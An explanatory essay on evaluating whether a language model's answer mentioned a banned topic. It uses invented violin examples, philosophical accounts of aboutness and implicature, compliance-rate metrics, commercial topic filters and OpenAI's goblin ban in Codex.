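# Judging Whether a Language Model Mentioned a Forbidden Topic

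## Deciding whether an answer mentioned a banned topic

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to written instructions. Some instructions ban the answer from mentioning a particular topic, called the forbidden topic. A bank may ban investment advice from its chat assistant, and a person who asks for a story may ban a subject they are tired of reading about. Judging whether the model obeyed the ban is usually quick. It is harder when the answer leaves out the forbidden word but describes the topic, hints at it, or avoids it so obviously that readers notice.

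*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile et al., 2024) calls this the Pink Elephant Problem, because people told not to picture a pink elephant cannot help picturing one. In the paper's version, the model must avoid discussing one entity and instead discuss a preferred one, the "Grey Elephant". Other people write bans with "mention", "use", "reference" or "hint at" instead of "discuss", and these verbs do not all forbid the same things.

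### One request and six answers

Suppose a user asks a model for a short story and adds, "Don't mention violins." The case is invented, and so are these six answers to it:

- (A) "Clara lifted the violin out of its case and began to play."
- (B) "Clara took her grandfather's fiddle down from the wall." Or, in another draft, "Clara's grandfather had been a violinist."
- (C) "She tucked the polished wooden thing under her chin, drew the bow across its strings and shut her eyes."
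- (D) "Clara sat in the second row of the orchestra with rosin on her fingers and hoped that the conductor would not look her way."
- (E) A story about a wedding at which no band plays, nobody sings and the guests eat in silence.
- (F) "As you asked, I have left violins out." A story about a baker follows, and no instrument appears in it.

A clearly breaks the ban, but people will disagree about B. A fiddle is a violin, so B counts as a mention if the ban covers the instrument, but not if it covers only the word. "Violinist" raises a different problem because it contains the forbidden word but refers to a person. Players of Taboo, a party game in which one describes a word without using the words on a card, have a rule for this. The prompt in *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the game, forbids the words on the card and any word with the same root. Under that rule,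 "violinist" breaks the ban and "fiddle" doesn't, unless the card also lists "fiddle".

C contains no form of the word, but most readers will take it to describe a violin, even though a viola also goes under the chin. Models do give answers like this. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked for a story that did not reveal it. The instruction was "Do not mention this word, reference it, or hint at it in any way". When the word was "violin", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" and its bow. That description clearly violates the instruction, though it is arguable whether it would violate "Don't mention violins".

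D doesn't refer to any instrument. Violinists rub rosin on their bows, but so do cellists. A reader who knows orchestras will probably think of a violin within a sentence, while one who doesn't will see a nervous woman with sticky fingers, so the verdict on D depends partly on the reader. Holtzman and West have a real counterpart here too. With "lighthouse" as the secret word, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens, and the guessing model named the word on its first try.

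An experiment in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also found that bans removed most explicit mentions, but the answers were still more strongly associated with the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that omitted it. However, an answer can be associated with a concept without mentioning it. A story about an orchestra is more closely associated with violins than a story about plumbing is, but it may still satisfy a user who only wanted the violins removed.

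E looks safe. The objection is that a wedding without any music makes a reader wonder why there is none. Holtzman and West saw something like this when they instructed models to avoid every theme and image connected with a secret word. When the word was "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off far too fast. A guesser could use such avoidance to choose between two stories, but could almost never use it to name the word. E also leaves out all music when the user only asked for no violins, but that is a flaw in the story's quality and should be scored separately.

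The story in F has no violins, but a note in the response uses the word to say so. Whether that counts as a mention depends on where the answer begins. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked models to put their text between answer tags. A program checked only the text between the tags, or the whole response if the tags were missing. A note like the one in F would therefore not be checked if it came before the tags, but it would count as a breach if the model left the tags out. Twelve of the 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used them only 47% of the time.

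Companies that build products on a model may want something like F. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an airline whose assistant must not discuss the weather. If a customer asks about the weather, the model should say that it can't discuss it. A judge who counted that reply as a mention would penalize behaviour that Anthropic asks for. The sample instruction in Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* instead prescribes one fixed reply that names none of the prohibited topics, which include politics and religion. Unlike the airline's customer, the user in the violin case set the ban herself, so she hardly needs to be told about it.

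Knowing why the user wanted no violins would settle much of the disagreement. If the story is for a child who is getting a violin in the morning, D could spoil the surprise. If the user is mourning a violinist, C may hurt as much as A. If the user teaches creative writing and is tired of reading the word "violin", B and C are fine. But users seldom give their reasons, and Anthropic warns its models that businesses won't always give theirs. So the judge has to decide beforehand whether to count only the word itself, any reference to the thing, or anything that lets a reader work it out.

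### What a compliance rate counts

The compliance rate is the share of answers that, in the judge's view, kept the ban. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, write the same quantity for any instruction $c$ over a set of responses $R$:

$$\mathrm{SCC}_c = \frac{\sum_{r \in R} \mathrm{is\_followed}(c, r)}{|R|}$$

For a yes-or-no verdict, "is_followed" is 1 if response $r$ obeys the instruction and 0 if it does not. The division is trivial. Everything that people could quarrel about sits inside "is_followed", as five possible standards for the six violin answers make plain:

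| What counts as a mention | Answers that break the ban | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| The word "violin" or "violins" in the story itself | A | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| The word "violin" or "violins" anywhere in the response | A, F | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Any word or description in the story that refers to the instrument | A, B, C | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Anything in the response from which a reader could work out the topic | A, B, C, D, F | 1 of 6 (17%) |
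| All of that, and a conspicuous gap as well | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0 of 6 (0%) |

An answer is a near-violation if it breaks the ban under one reasonable definition of mentioning but not under another. B, C, D and F are all near-violations. E is one only if it is reasonable to count a gap as a mention, and few users would think so.

The more near-violations a sample contains, the more the compliance rate depends on whether they count as violations. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 900 are clean, 40 name the topic outright and 60 are near-violations. Counting all the near-violations raises the number of violations from 40 to 100, but lowers the compliance rate only from 96% to 90%. The difference can be much larger for open-ended stories. The secret word appeared in none of Holtzman and West's stories, so searching for it would have given a compliance rate of 100%, even though the instruction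 also forbade hints.

A false alarm is an answer that a judge wrongly counts as a violation, and a miss is a violation that the judge wrongly passes. Both depend on the team's standard for a violation. Suppose the team counts any reference to the instrument inside the story, by word or by description, and people using that standard label A, B and C as the violations among the six answers. A program that searches each answer for the whole words "violin" and "violins" catches A, raises a false alarm on F, and misses B and C. If the team instead counts anything that gives the topic away, F is no longer a false alarm and D becomes a miss, even though the program hasn't changed.

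A judge can make such mistakes and still report the correct rate. A judge who flags A, B and D has missed C and wrongly flagged D, but still reports 50%, the same rate as in the team's own labels, because the two errors cancel out. The team can find these errors only by comparing the judge's label with its own for each answer.

A ban also tends to come with other instructions, so "compliance" can mean following a single instruction or following all of them. When Vasileva gave models eight instructions at once, they followed about 41% of the individual instructions and satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of cases. The compliance rate for a ban measures only how often models obey the ban.

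### Who needs the verdict

Developers who test whether models follow instructions have to judge many answers. Vasileva's benchmark covers 36 kinds of instruction, including a forbidden word, and involves 369,753 checks. No team reads that many answers, so fixed programs do the checking. Vasileva did not use language models as judges because they struggle with the same large sets of instructions that the tested models fail to follow. But a program that looks for a forbidden word will always pass C and D. Purpura and colleagues also use programs to check their word-level instructions, one of which begins "Do not use keywords like" and continues with a list. A person could fairly take "like" to include near synonyms.

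Operators, the companies and individuals who build products on a model, usually forbid topics for commercial or legal reasons, and occasionally for taste. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for example, describes an instruction the company added to curb mentions of goblins in its coding tool Codex. Amazon's cloud business AWS sells a filter that checks user prompts and model responses against a list of denied topics. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* advises customers to define each topic in a "crisp and precise manner", in at most 200 characters. Its sample definition for cryptocurrencies covers investing in, selling, transacting in and procuring them. An explanation of how much electricity a cryptocurrency network uses would seem to fall outside this definition, although it mentions cryptocurrency. AWS also tells customers not to use denied topics to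 catch particular names or words, and offers a separate word filter for that. An operator who wants to block both a topic and particular words therefore has to set up both filters.

*DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) introduces a test for commercial bans of this kind at the Chinese company Tencent, covering competitors, out-of-scope topics and private data. A language model rewrote the questions that tempt a model to break a ban, removing telltale wording but keeping the risk of a leak, so that the tested model can't score well by reacting to keywords. Of the 700 test items, 100 are legitimate questions from the same business settings. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect compliance rate despite being useless to the operator.

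A loose definition matters most to researchers who compare models, because it can reverse a ranking. Under a search for the word, a model that always writes like C scores 100% and one that always writes like F scores 0%, while a standard that counts descriptions in the story reverses those scores. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examined a related problem, deciding whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint in the question. A pattern search, an automatic pipeline and a language model gave different rates on the same texts. For one kind of hint, almost all the disagreement between the pipeline and the language model was over whether a mention played any part in the reasoning.

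All three groups can follow the same order of work. They first define mentioning and write a rule that settles in advance how to treat fiddles, rosin and polite notes. People then label a sample of answers under the rule, and these labels become the reference for checking the automatic methods: word searches, numerical measures of closeness in meaning, language models as judges, and tests of whether a reader can guess the topic. The groups then compare the errors each method makes and, last, report the compliance rate together with the definition and method behind it. The definition comes first because a group that starts with a word search, which takes five minutes to write, adopts the search's definition without choosing it. Under that definition, F breaks the ban and C keeps it.

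## Three definitions of mentioning a topic

The violin ban can be read as forbidding the word, the instrument, or anything that reveals it. Each reading needs a definition exact enough that two people can apply it separately and then see where they differ. Below, $a$ is the whole answer, including a note like the one in F, and $t$ is the forbidden topic.

A lexical mention occurs when a word in the answer is on a fixed list $L$ or shares a stem with a word on it. The stem is the part that "violin", "violins" and "violinist" have in common.

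$$\exists\, w \in a,\ \exists\, \ell \in L:\quad \mathrm{stem}(w) = \mathrm{stem}(\ell)$$

A semantic mention occurs when any passage, from a single word to the whole answer, refers to the topic or describes it. For example, a passage refers to a violin if it picks one out by a name, synonym, pronoun or phrase. It describes a violin if it gives an object's features and they are recognizably a violin's.

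An inferential mention occurs when the answer raises a reader's probability that $t$ is the hidden topic:

$$P(t \mid a, K) > P(t \mid K)$$

Here $K$ is the background, everything the reader knew before reading, and the bar means "given". Answers that name or describe violins also raise this probability, so the inferential definition matters mainly for answers that do neither.

With a list that contains only "violin", the six answers come out like this:

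| Answer | Lexical | Semantic | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the violin in its case) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, first draft ("fiddle") | No | Yes | Yes |
| B, second draft ("violinist") | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C (the polished wooden thing) | No | Yes | Yes |
| D (rosin in the orchestra) | No | No | Yes, if the reader knows about rosin |
| E (the silent wedding) | No | No | Barely, and only if the reader knows of a ban |
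| F (the polite note) | Yes | Yes, though some would dispute it | Yes |

### The word and the thing

People and programs that apply the lexical definition with the same list will agree on every answer, and their answers won't change over time. The drawback is that C passes. Elisabeth Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* has a neater example, in which evolutionary psychologists refer to "the Four F's" of fighting, fleeing, feeding and mating. Everyone supplies the missing word, but a word search wouldn't find it because it isn't in the text.

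One reply is that the word may be all the user minds. For the creative-writing teacher, the lexical definition is simply correct.

The team could also lengthen the list. Adding "fiddle" would catch the first draft of B, but it would also catch a character who is "on the fiddle", which in Britain means that he is cheating somebody. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but not the circumstances can't tell whether the man has a bad habit or has trapped his hand in a tool. A list can't separate such senses because it contains only spellings. Nor could any list catch C without flagging much English fiction, because C describes the violin with words like "wooden" and "chin".

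Philosophers also distinguish using a word from mentioning it. In "Violins are expensive", the writer uses the word to talk about instruments. In "'Violin' has six letters", the writer mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Logicians such as W. V. Quine used quotation marks to keep the two apart. Donald Davidson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recalled that his teachers introduced quotation with "a stern sermon" on the sin of confusing them. A person who mentions violins in the everyday sense is therefore using the word "violin" in the philosophical sense.

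The lexical definition counts both of those sentences as mentions, while the semantic definition counts only the one about instruments. This distinction causes a problem for notes like F. "I have left violins out" uses the word, whereas "The word 'violin' does not appear below" only mentions it, so a strict judge would flag the first note and pass the second. But both notes serve the same purpose for the user, and it would be odd for the verdict to depend on quotation marks. The distinction is more useful for interpreting the ban than for judging the answer, because a judge should find out whether the user wants to avoid a word or the thing it refers to.

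### What a passage is about

Under the semantic definition, a passage mentions a topic if it refers to it in any wording, so someone who writes "fiddle" has mentioned a violin. Suppose one man says "Harold Wilson is a great man" and another, while Wilson is Prime Minister, says "The British Prime Minister is a great man". Grice left open whether they have said the same thing, but a judge doesn't need to decide, because both have mentioned Wilson.

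Texts that seem to concern the topic but never refer to it are harder to judge. Nelson Goodman's paper "About" (1961) begins with a puzzle of this kind, which Hart describes in *Aboutness* (1981), a dissertation on Goodman's theory. "Maine has many lakes" is about Maine. "Aroostook County grows potatoes" seems to be about Maine too, because the county is in Maine, and so does "New England is north of Pennsylvania", because Maine is in New England. But if talk about a thing were always also about whatever contains it and whatever it contains, every statement would be about Maine. A remark about a potato in Peru, for example, would be about the Earth, which contains the potato, and therefore about Maine, which the Earth also contains.

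Judges can make the same mistake with violins. Rosin is associated with the bow, the bow with the violin, the violin with the orchestra, and the orchestra with the concert hall. A judge that follows these associations can end up counting a story about the hall's caterer as a mention of violins.

Goodman avoided this problem by distinguishing absolute aboutness from relative aboutness. The potato sentence is about Maine only relative to another statement, that Aroostook County is in Maine. Likewise, D is about violins only relative to the statement that violinists handle rosin, while A is about violins on its own. Hart doubts that our ordinary idea of "about" ever included the two principles behind the problem. That may be true for ordinary readers, but a judge who already knows the forbidden topic and is looking for traces of it may be more inclined to apply those principles.

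Goodman still needed a test for absolute aboutness. He first considered the test that a statement is about Maine if it implies some statement that mentions Maine. This test is far too broad. "Clara sat down" implies "Clara sat down or violins are expensive," because an "or" statement is true whenever one half is true. The longer statement mentions violins, so "Clara sat down" would be about violins.

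What was missing, Goodman thought, was selectivity. "Clara sat down" yields a parallel statement about tubas, and about everything else, so it tells us nothing about violins in particular. In his final version, a statement $S$ is absolutely about a thing $k$ if and only if there is a statement $T$ such that:

- $S$ implies $T$;
- $T$ contains an expression that designates $k$;
- $S$ does not imply the generalization of $T$ with respect to any part of that expression.

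The generalization is the statement that results from replacing the expression or part with "anything whatever". The words "any part" prevent people from reintroducing Maine through a description such as "a State that contains Aroostook County".

Nobody will run this test on short stories, but a judge can still check for selectivity by substituting other things for the violin. "She began to play" also fits a tuba, and D also fits a cello or a double bass. Besides the violin, C fits a viola and very little else, which is a good reason to say that C describes the instrument and D doesn't.

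Yablo (2014), in *Aboutness*, also distinguishes the parts of what someone says from its mere consequences. Someone who says that snow is white and expensive has said that it is white, but someone who says only that snow is white hasn't said that it is white or expensive, although that follows. This helps with the second draft of B. Playing the violin is part of being a violinist, so someone who calls Clara's grandfather a violinist has said that he played the violin, even though the noun refers to a man. A reader of D can conclude that there were probably violins in the room, but the writer hasn't said so. Yablo also ties a sentence's subject matter to the ways it could be true or false. D would still be true if somebody removed every violin from the orchestra, provided that Clara plays the cello.

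A sentence can mention something without being about it. Hart quotes an account by Gilbert Ryle on which a sentence is often about whatever its grammatical subject names. On that account, A is about Clara and mentions the violin in passing. A would therefore break a ban on "mentioning" violins but might not break a ban on "discussing" them.

One of Hart's conditions for any theory of aboutness is that a sentence and its negation are about the same things. Judges can use this condition as it stands. By this condition, "No violin hung on the wall" mentions violins as much as "A violin hung on the wall" does. The condition also divides E into two kinds of story, neither of which mentions violins. If the narrator writes that no band played, the story mentions music and would break a ban on music. If the narrator never brings music up, the story does neither.

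F's note counts as a mention under the definition because it refers to violins, and the fact that it only denies something doesn't change that. An example from Rudolf Carnap, which Hart also discusses, gives a better reason for excluding the note. Carnap held that "Yesterday's lecture was about Babylon" tells us nothing about the town, because what we know of Babylon's properties would be the same whether the sentence was true or false. Similarly, F's note tells the user about the story and nothing about violins. Hart argues against Carnap's general view of aboutness, but the example does explain why the note seems harmless. A team that wants to allow such notes can write an exemption for them.

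The semantic definition's weakness is that nobody can tell exactly where description begins. Suppose a writer makes C vaguer with each draft, from "Clara tucks the wooden thing under her chin and draws the bow" to "She raises the instrument to her chin," then "She raises the instrument," then "She begins to play," and finally "There is music." At some point the text stops describing a violin, but two careful judges may disagree about where.

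The best reply is that no sensible judge would pass the first of those drafts or flag the last. For the drafts in between, a team can set a limit, for instance that a passage describes the violin if it fits no more than one other instrument. The number is arbitrary, but it gives judges the same cutoff.

### What a reader can work out

The inferential definition has an obvious measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the reader's probability after reading and before it:

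$$\log_2 \frac{P(t \mid a, K)}{P(t \mid K)}$$

The result is in bits, and each bit stands for one doubling of the probability. Suppose the reader has a list of 15 candidate topics and no reason to prefer any of them. Each topic's prior, its probability before reading, is $1/15$, or about 6.7%. If the reader gives "violin" 60% after reading the answer, the probability has risen ninefold, and $\log_2 9$ is about 3.2 bits. Complete certainty would be a fifteenfold rise, or about 3.9 bits. The measure is zero if the probability doesn't change and negative if it falls.

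A ninefold rise in probability can still reveal little. With 1,500 candidates, the same 3.2 bits would raise the reader's probability for the secret from 0.07% to 0.6%, leaving it quite safe. With only two candidates, the measure can't exceed one bit even if the reader becomes certain. A team should therefore look at the final probability as well as the rise.

Both depend on who is reading and on which topics the reader has in mind. The table shows D under three sets of invented assumptions, each with a prior of $1/15$:

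| Candidates | Reader | Probability of "violin" after D | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 unrelated topics, of which only the violin is musical | Knows about rosin | 90% | 3.8 bits |
| 15 orchestral instruments | Knows about rosin | 25% | 1.9 bits |
| 15 orchestral instruments | Doesn't know about rosin | 6.7% | 0 bits |

In the middle row, the reader divides the probability equally among the violin, viola, cello and double bass. The story is the same in all three rows.

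The measure also doesn't work if the reader is a judge who knows the forbidden topic. That judge gives "violin" a probability of 100% both before and after reading, so every answer scores zero, even A. To apply the inferential definition, a team needs readers who don't know the topic, and it can estimate the probabilities by testing what they guess.

Under a literal reading of the definition, almost any related text is a mention. If a plumber in the story hums a tune, the reader's probability for "violin" might go from 6.7% to 8%. That is only about a quarter of a bit, but any rise counts. This is Goodman's puzzle again, since with enough background knowledge nearly every text is slightly about violins.

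A threshold solves most of the problem. A team can require that the final probability exceed one half, meaning that the reader considers the violin more likely than all the other candidates combined. The humming plumber then passes, and D fails only in the top row. This requirement is also closer to what people mean when they say an answer "gives the topic away".

The verdict still depends on the reader, but some bans are about a particular reader. If a child is getting a violin in the morning, D spoils the surprise if she plays in a youth orchestra, but not if she has never seen an orchestra. Grice describes two adults who talk obscurely in front of a child so that they can understand each other without the child understanding them. A definition that gave the same verdict for every listener would miss this difference. A team that uses the inferential definition should state the reader, the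 candidates, the background and the threshold along with the result, because the definition can't be applied without them.

### Hints and denials

Many bans, including the one in Holtzman and West's experiment, also forbid the model to "hint". A hint is intentional, unlike a clue that a reader happens to pick up. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker implies without saying it, and Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, stresses that the speaker implies it intentionally. For example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said nothing bad about the friend, but the listener can only make sense of the remark about prison by supposing that the speaker thinks the friend is potentially dishonest.

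This example illustrates the core of Grice's theory. Listeners assume that speakers are trying to be helpful, which includes being relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for an assumption that would make sense of it. The remark carries a conversational implicature only if that assumption is needed to make sense of it and the speaker expects the listener to be able to see that. Even a listener who grasps the implicature at once must be able to support it with an argument. Similarly, it would be reasonable to ask judges who flag a hint to write down the steps that lead from the answer to the topic.

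D doesn't meet these conditions. Rosin on a player's fingers is an ordinary detail, and the sentence also makes sense if Clara plays the cello, so readers don't need to assume anything about violins to understand it. A good guesser may still name the violin, so D can give the topic away without hinting at it. D therefore arguably follows the instruction "don't hint at violins" but breaks "don't let her find out".

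C describes the violin outright, even though it looks like a hint. Grice gives a similar example, in which a reviewer writes that Miss X produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home" instead of writing that she sang it. The reader wonders why the reviewer chose such a roundabout phrase and concludes that the singing was dreadful. The reviewer hints at how bad the singing was, but describes the singing itself. If C hints at anything, it hints at the reason for its roundabout wording, perhaps that Clara is too young to know the word or that somebody has told the writer not to use it.

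Grice also shows when leaving something out can communicate. In one example, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job but praises only his English and attendance. The silence about philosophy is damning because the reader expected to hear about it. In another, somebody at a tea party calls Mrs X an old bag, and after an appalled pause another guest remarks on the lovely weather. The change of subject works as a rebuke because everyone heard the insult. Readers have much less reason to find meaning in E's omission of a violin. They may expect some music in a wedding story, but few expect a violin, and only the user who wrote the ban could take the omission as a comment on it.

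F is what Grice calls opting out. His example is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed", in which the speaker openly declines to give information. Opting out reveals little as long as the speaker doesn't name the topic, but F names it.

Camp's account of insinuation applies when a judge suspects a hint that the writer would deny. Camp describes insinuation as using an innocent sentence to convey a risky message that the speaker can later disown. In 2017 former FBI director James Comey testified that President Trump had told him "I hope you can let this go" about an investigation of Michael Flynn. Comey said that he took this as a direction, and Senator James Risch objected that Trump had not worded it as one. In Camp's view, a speaker keeps plausible deniability only as long as the sentence has at least one reasonable interpretation that fits the conversation and doesn't carry the objectionable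 message.

The word "reasonable" matters here because, as *Sounds of Silence, or Are We Responsible for What We Avoid Saying* (Blog of the APA, 2017) points out, insinuation would be a "get out of jail free" card if even a remote reinterpretation were enough. Some philosophers come close to accepting that. Camp quotes Elizabeth Fricker, who holds that nobody can pin an insinuation on a speaker, because the speaker can always lie about a private intention. Camp replies that the test is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words, not what the speaker privately intended.

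Camp's standard has a considerable advantage for judging models, because people disagree about whether a language model intends anything and the judge doesn't have to settle that question. Monaco argues in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* that a speaker can insinuate something without planning to deny it later, so a judge who flags a hint doesn't need to show that the model had such a plan.

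Under Camp's standard, deniability depends on the breadth of the ban as much as on the wording of the answer. D passes because Clara may well be a cellist. If the user had banned all string instruments, D would fail, because the violin, viola, cello and double bass readings would all break the ban.

### Content, inference and influence

People judging a suspicious answer often confuse three questions: what the text refers to or describes, what a reader can infer from it, and what influenced the model that wrote it. Each question needs different evidence. A judge can answer the first by reading the text. The second requires consulting a reader or making assumptions about one. The third depends on what the model would have written without the ban, which a single answer can't show.

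Any of the three can be present without the others. The sentence "She unpacked the Guarneri" refers to a violin by the Guarneri family of Italian violin makers, but a reader who has never heard of the family can't infer that. A guesser may get "violin" from D when the user had banned cellos. A model unaffected by the ban may still write A, which refers to a violin.

Influence is easiest to mistake for a mention in case E. A judge who knows the ban sees a wedding without music, concludes that the model was thinking about violins, and marks a violation. But the user asked the model to leave violins out, and a ban must change some answers to be useful, so obeying it is a kind of influence. The stronger association with the forbidden concept in the white bear experiment is evidence of such influence.

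To measure influence, a team has to run the same request many times with the ban and many times without it. Suppose 4 of 200 stories written without the ban are about weddings with no music, compared with 16 of 200 written with the ban. If the ban never adds music to a story, then it caused the lack of music in about 12 of the 16. Nobody can tell which 12, so the result can't show whether the ban influenced any particular one of the 16 stories.

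Influence can still leak into inference, and Bayes' rule shows how. The ratio inside the logarithm can also be written the other way round:

$$\frac{P(t \mid a, K)}{P(t \mid K)} = \frac{P(a \mid t, K)}{P(a \mid K)}$$

The right-hand side compares how likely this answer would be if $t$ were the hidden topic with how likely it is overall. If a ban on violins makes silent weddings more common, a silent wedding is some evidence of that ban, at least to a reader who knows the model was avoiding something.

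The evidence is usually weak. Suppose 3 of the 15 candidates are musical, and the reader thinks a silent wedding is four times as likely under a ban on a musical topic as under any other ban. Each musical topic then gets a probability of $4/(3 \times 4 + 12 \times 1)$, or about 17%. This is a rise of 1.3 bits for the violin, so E counts as a mention if any rise is enough. But the other two musical topics rise just as much, so the reader still has no reason to choose the violin over them. Holtzman and West's guesser was in much the same position when avoidance was its only evidence.

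## Writing a rule for the borderline cases

A written rule settles the borderline cases before anyone reads an answer. The reason for the ban is the best guide to how each case should be decided.

### Starting from the purpose

Most topic bans exist to stop a verbal habit, to avoid upsetting someone or to keep a secret. A team can usually tell which purpose a ban serves by asking what would go wrong if the model broke it.

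A ban on a verbal habit needs only a lexical rule, which checks for the word itself, because the word is the nuisance. Such habits annoy people mainly through repetition. OpenAI wrote that a single goblin in its models' answers "could be harmless, even charming". For this kind of ban, counting uses per thousand answers may work better than judging each answer separately.

A ban meant to spare a user distress, like that of the user mourning a violinist, needs a semantic rule with limits. Rosin, concert halls or Tuesday evenings might also upset this user, but no judge could apply a rule against everything that reminds a stranger of his loss. If he wants the model to avoid orchestras as well, he has to say so.

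A ban that protects a secret needs an inferential rule, which can be more lenient or stricter than a word search. Suppose the child who is getting a violin in the morning hears a bedtime story that names every instrument in the orchestra once. The story contains the forbidden word, but the rule would allow it because she learns nothing about her present. The rule might forbid D, which could reveal the present without using the word.

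When the user gives no reason for forbidding the topic, the semantic reading is the safest default, because a lexical rule would pass C and a strict inferential rule would fail D. The team should record that it guessed the purpose, so that anyone who knows the real purpose can correct the rule.

### The goblin ban, phrase by phrase

The wording of OpenAI's ban on mentioning goblins doesn't match its purpose. The ban is part of the instructions OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex. Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog on 28 April. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", adds "other animals or creatures", and makes an exception for any creature that is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

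The ban was almost certainly meant to stop a habit. OpenAI traced the model's mentions of goblins and other creatures to training that had rewarded metaphors about them. The technology site Futurism collected examples from users, including one who said the model kept calling bugs "goblins" and "gremlins" and another who got "goblin with a flashlight" in a remark about a bug fix. The excerpt of the instructions in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* also sets the model's tone, which is consistent with a ban on a mannerism.

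"Talk about" describes that mannerism poorly. A model that writes "A little goblin in your parser is eating the commas" is talking about a bug, not a goblin. A judge who took "talk about" literally would pass the metaphors that OpenAI wanted to remove, so a rule for this ban should explicitly cover figures of speech.

The six named creatures are easier to judge. OpenAI found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the model's training data and classed them as further "tic words". It left frogs off the list after finding that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Two judges would apply this part of the ban the same way once they agreed on how to treat forms such as "goblin-like" and "trolling".

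The phrase "other animals or creatures" then brings frogs back in, along with every other species and most creatures from folklore. Programmers also routinely use animal words such as "mouse", "Python" and "bug". No sensible judge would flag "I fixed the bug", but the rule's wording doesn't exempt it. Lawyers often read "other" after a list as "other things of the same kind", but a pigeon and an ogre have little in common except that GPT-5.5 kept mentioning them. A better rule would define the class by that behaviour and forbid any creature that the model mentions as decoration.

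The adverbs in "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" make the exception sound narrow without giving judges a test. One workable test is to replace the creature with a plain word and see whether the user loses any information. If "goblin" becomes "bug" in the parser sentence, the user loses nothing. But a user whose fantasy game has a Goblin class in its code needs to know that the fault is in that class. "Query" should therefore include the user's files, since someone who types only "fix the crash" may have a Goblin class in their code.

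The invented sentences below show how the results of searching for the six listed words, singular or plural, compare with the decisions of a judge who reads the ban as a rule about style.

| Sentence from a coding assistant | Word search | Style rule |
|---|---|---|
| "A little goblin in your parser is eating the commas." | Caught | Breaks the ban |
| "A badger has been rummaging through your cache." | Not caught | Breaks the ban |
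| "Something small with pointed ears is stealing your memory." | Not caught | Breaks the ban |
| "The Goblin class never sets its health points." | Caught | Keeps the ban |
| "You can write this query in Gremlin." (a language for querying graph databases) | Caught | Keeps the ban |
| "The filter now hides posts by trolls." | Caught | Keeps the ban |
| "I fixed the bug in your Python script." | Not caught | Keeps the ban |

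A word search gets only two of these seven sentences right, but they are deliberately awkward, and the method was useful to OpenAI. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. Those counts presumably include some questions about fantasy games, but such questions would have to become suddenly more common to explain the rise. A count can therefore reveal a trend even when some of the hits are legitimate.

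Counting also helped OpenAI find the source of the goblin mentions. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality wrote 2.5% of all responses but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was about 78 times that of other responses, and it is hard to believe that its users were 78 times as likely to ask about goblins. A few miscounted mentions would not change that conclusion, but a verdict on a single answer has no such margin for error, so somebody has to read the sentence, as somebody presumably did with the mentions of frogs.

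OpenAI also published a command for users who want the model to talk about goblins again, which deletes every line of the instructions that contains "goblins". According to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, and the command should remove both copies. Word matching suits this task because OpenAI wrote the text and knows which word to look for, an advantage that judges of a model's answers don't have.

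### Word filters and topic filters

The goblin ban combines a list of words, an open class and an exception. Commercial filters handle the first two separately and have trouble with exceptions. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the word filter in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which is separate from denied topics, as an exact match on words and phrases of up to three words, with room for 10,000 entries. That is enough to cover a verbal habit, since an operator who wants to stop mentions of violins could enter "violin", "violins", "violinist", "fiddle" and the word for violin in fifty languages.

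For a denied topic, the operator instead writes a definition and can add up to five sample phrases. AWS explains that a definition represents "a theme or a subject" and that the filter takes context into account. It tells customers to leave out instructions, such as "Block all contents associated to cryptocurrency", and exceptions, such as everything "except medical information", so an operator couldn't include the goblin ban's "unless". The best available substitute is to define the unwanted behaviour directly, perhaps as "whimsical comparisons of software faults to animals or imaginary creatures". The Goblin class then needs no exception because the definition doesn't cover it.

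Both filters can miss a passing reference. A semantic rule would count "Clara took her grandfather's fiddle down from the wall" as a mention of violins. But the sentence contains no form of "violin", so the word filter would miss it unless the operator had thought to include "fiddle", and the topic filter might reasonably classify the story as being about Clara or her family rather than violins.

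AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a newer Standard tier that, according to the company, detects variations in wording better and supports more languages. This should help with synonyms and translations, though a customer would have to test how much. According to AWS's documentation, the Standard tier's topic filter also checks comments, variable names and function names in code. A rule for a coding tool should therefore specify whether a variable called `goblin_count` is a mention. It clearly shouldn't count if the user chose the name.

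Operators can also set either filter to report what it detects without blocking anything. This is an easy way to try out a rule, because a false alarm then takes the operator a few seconds to read and doesn't affect the user.

### Two precedents from law

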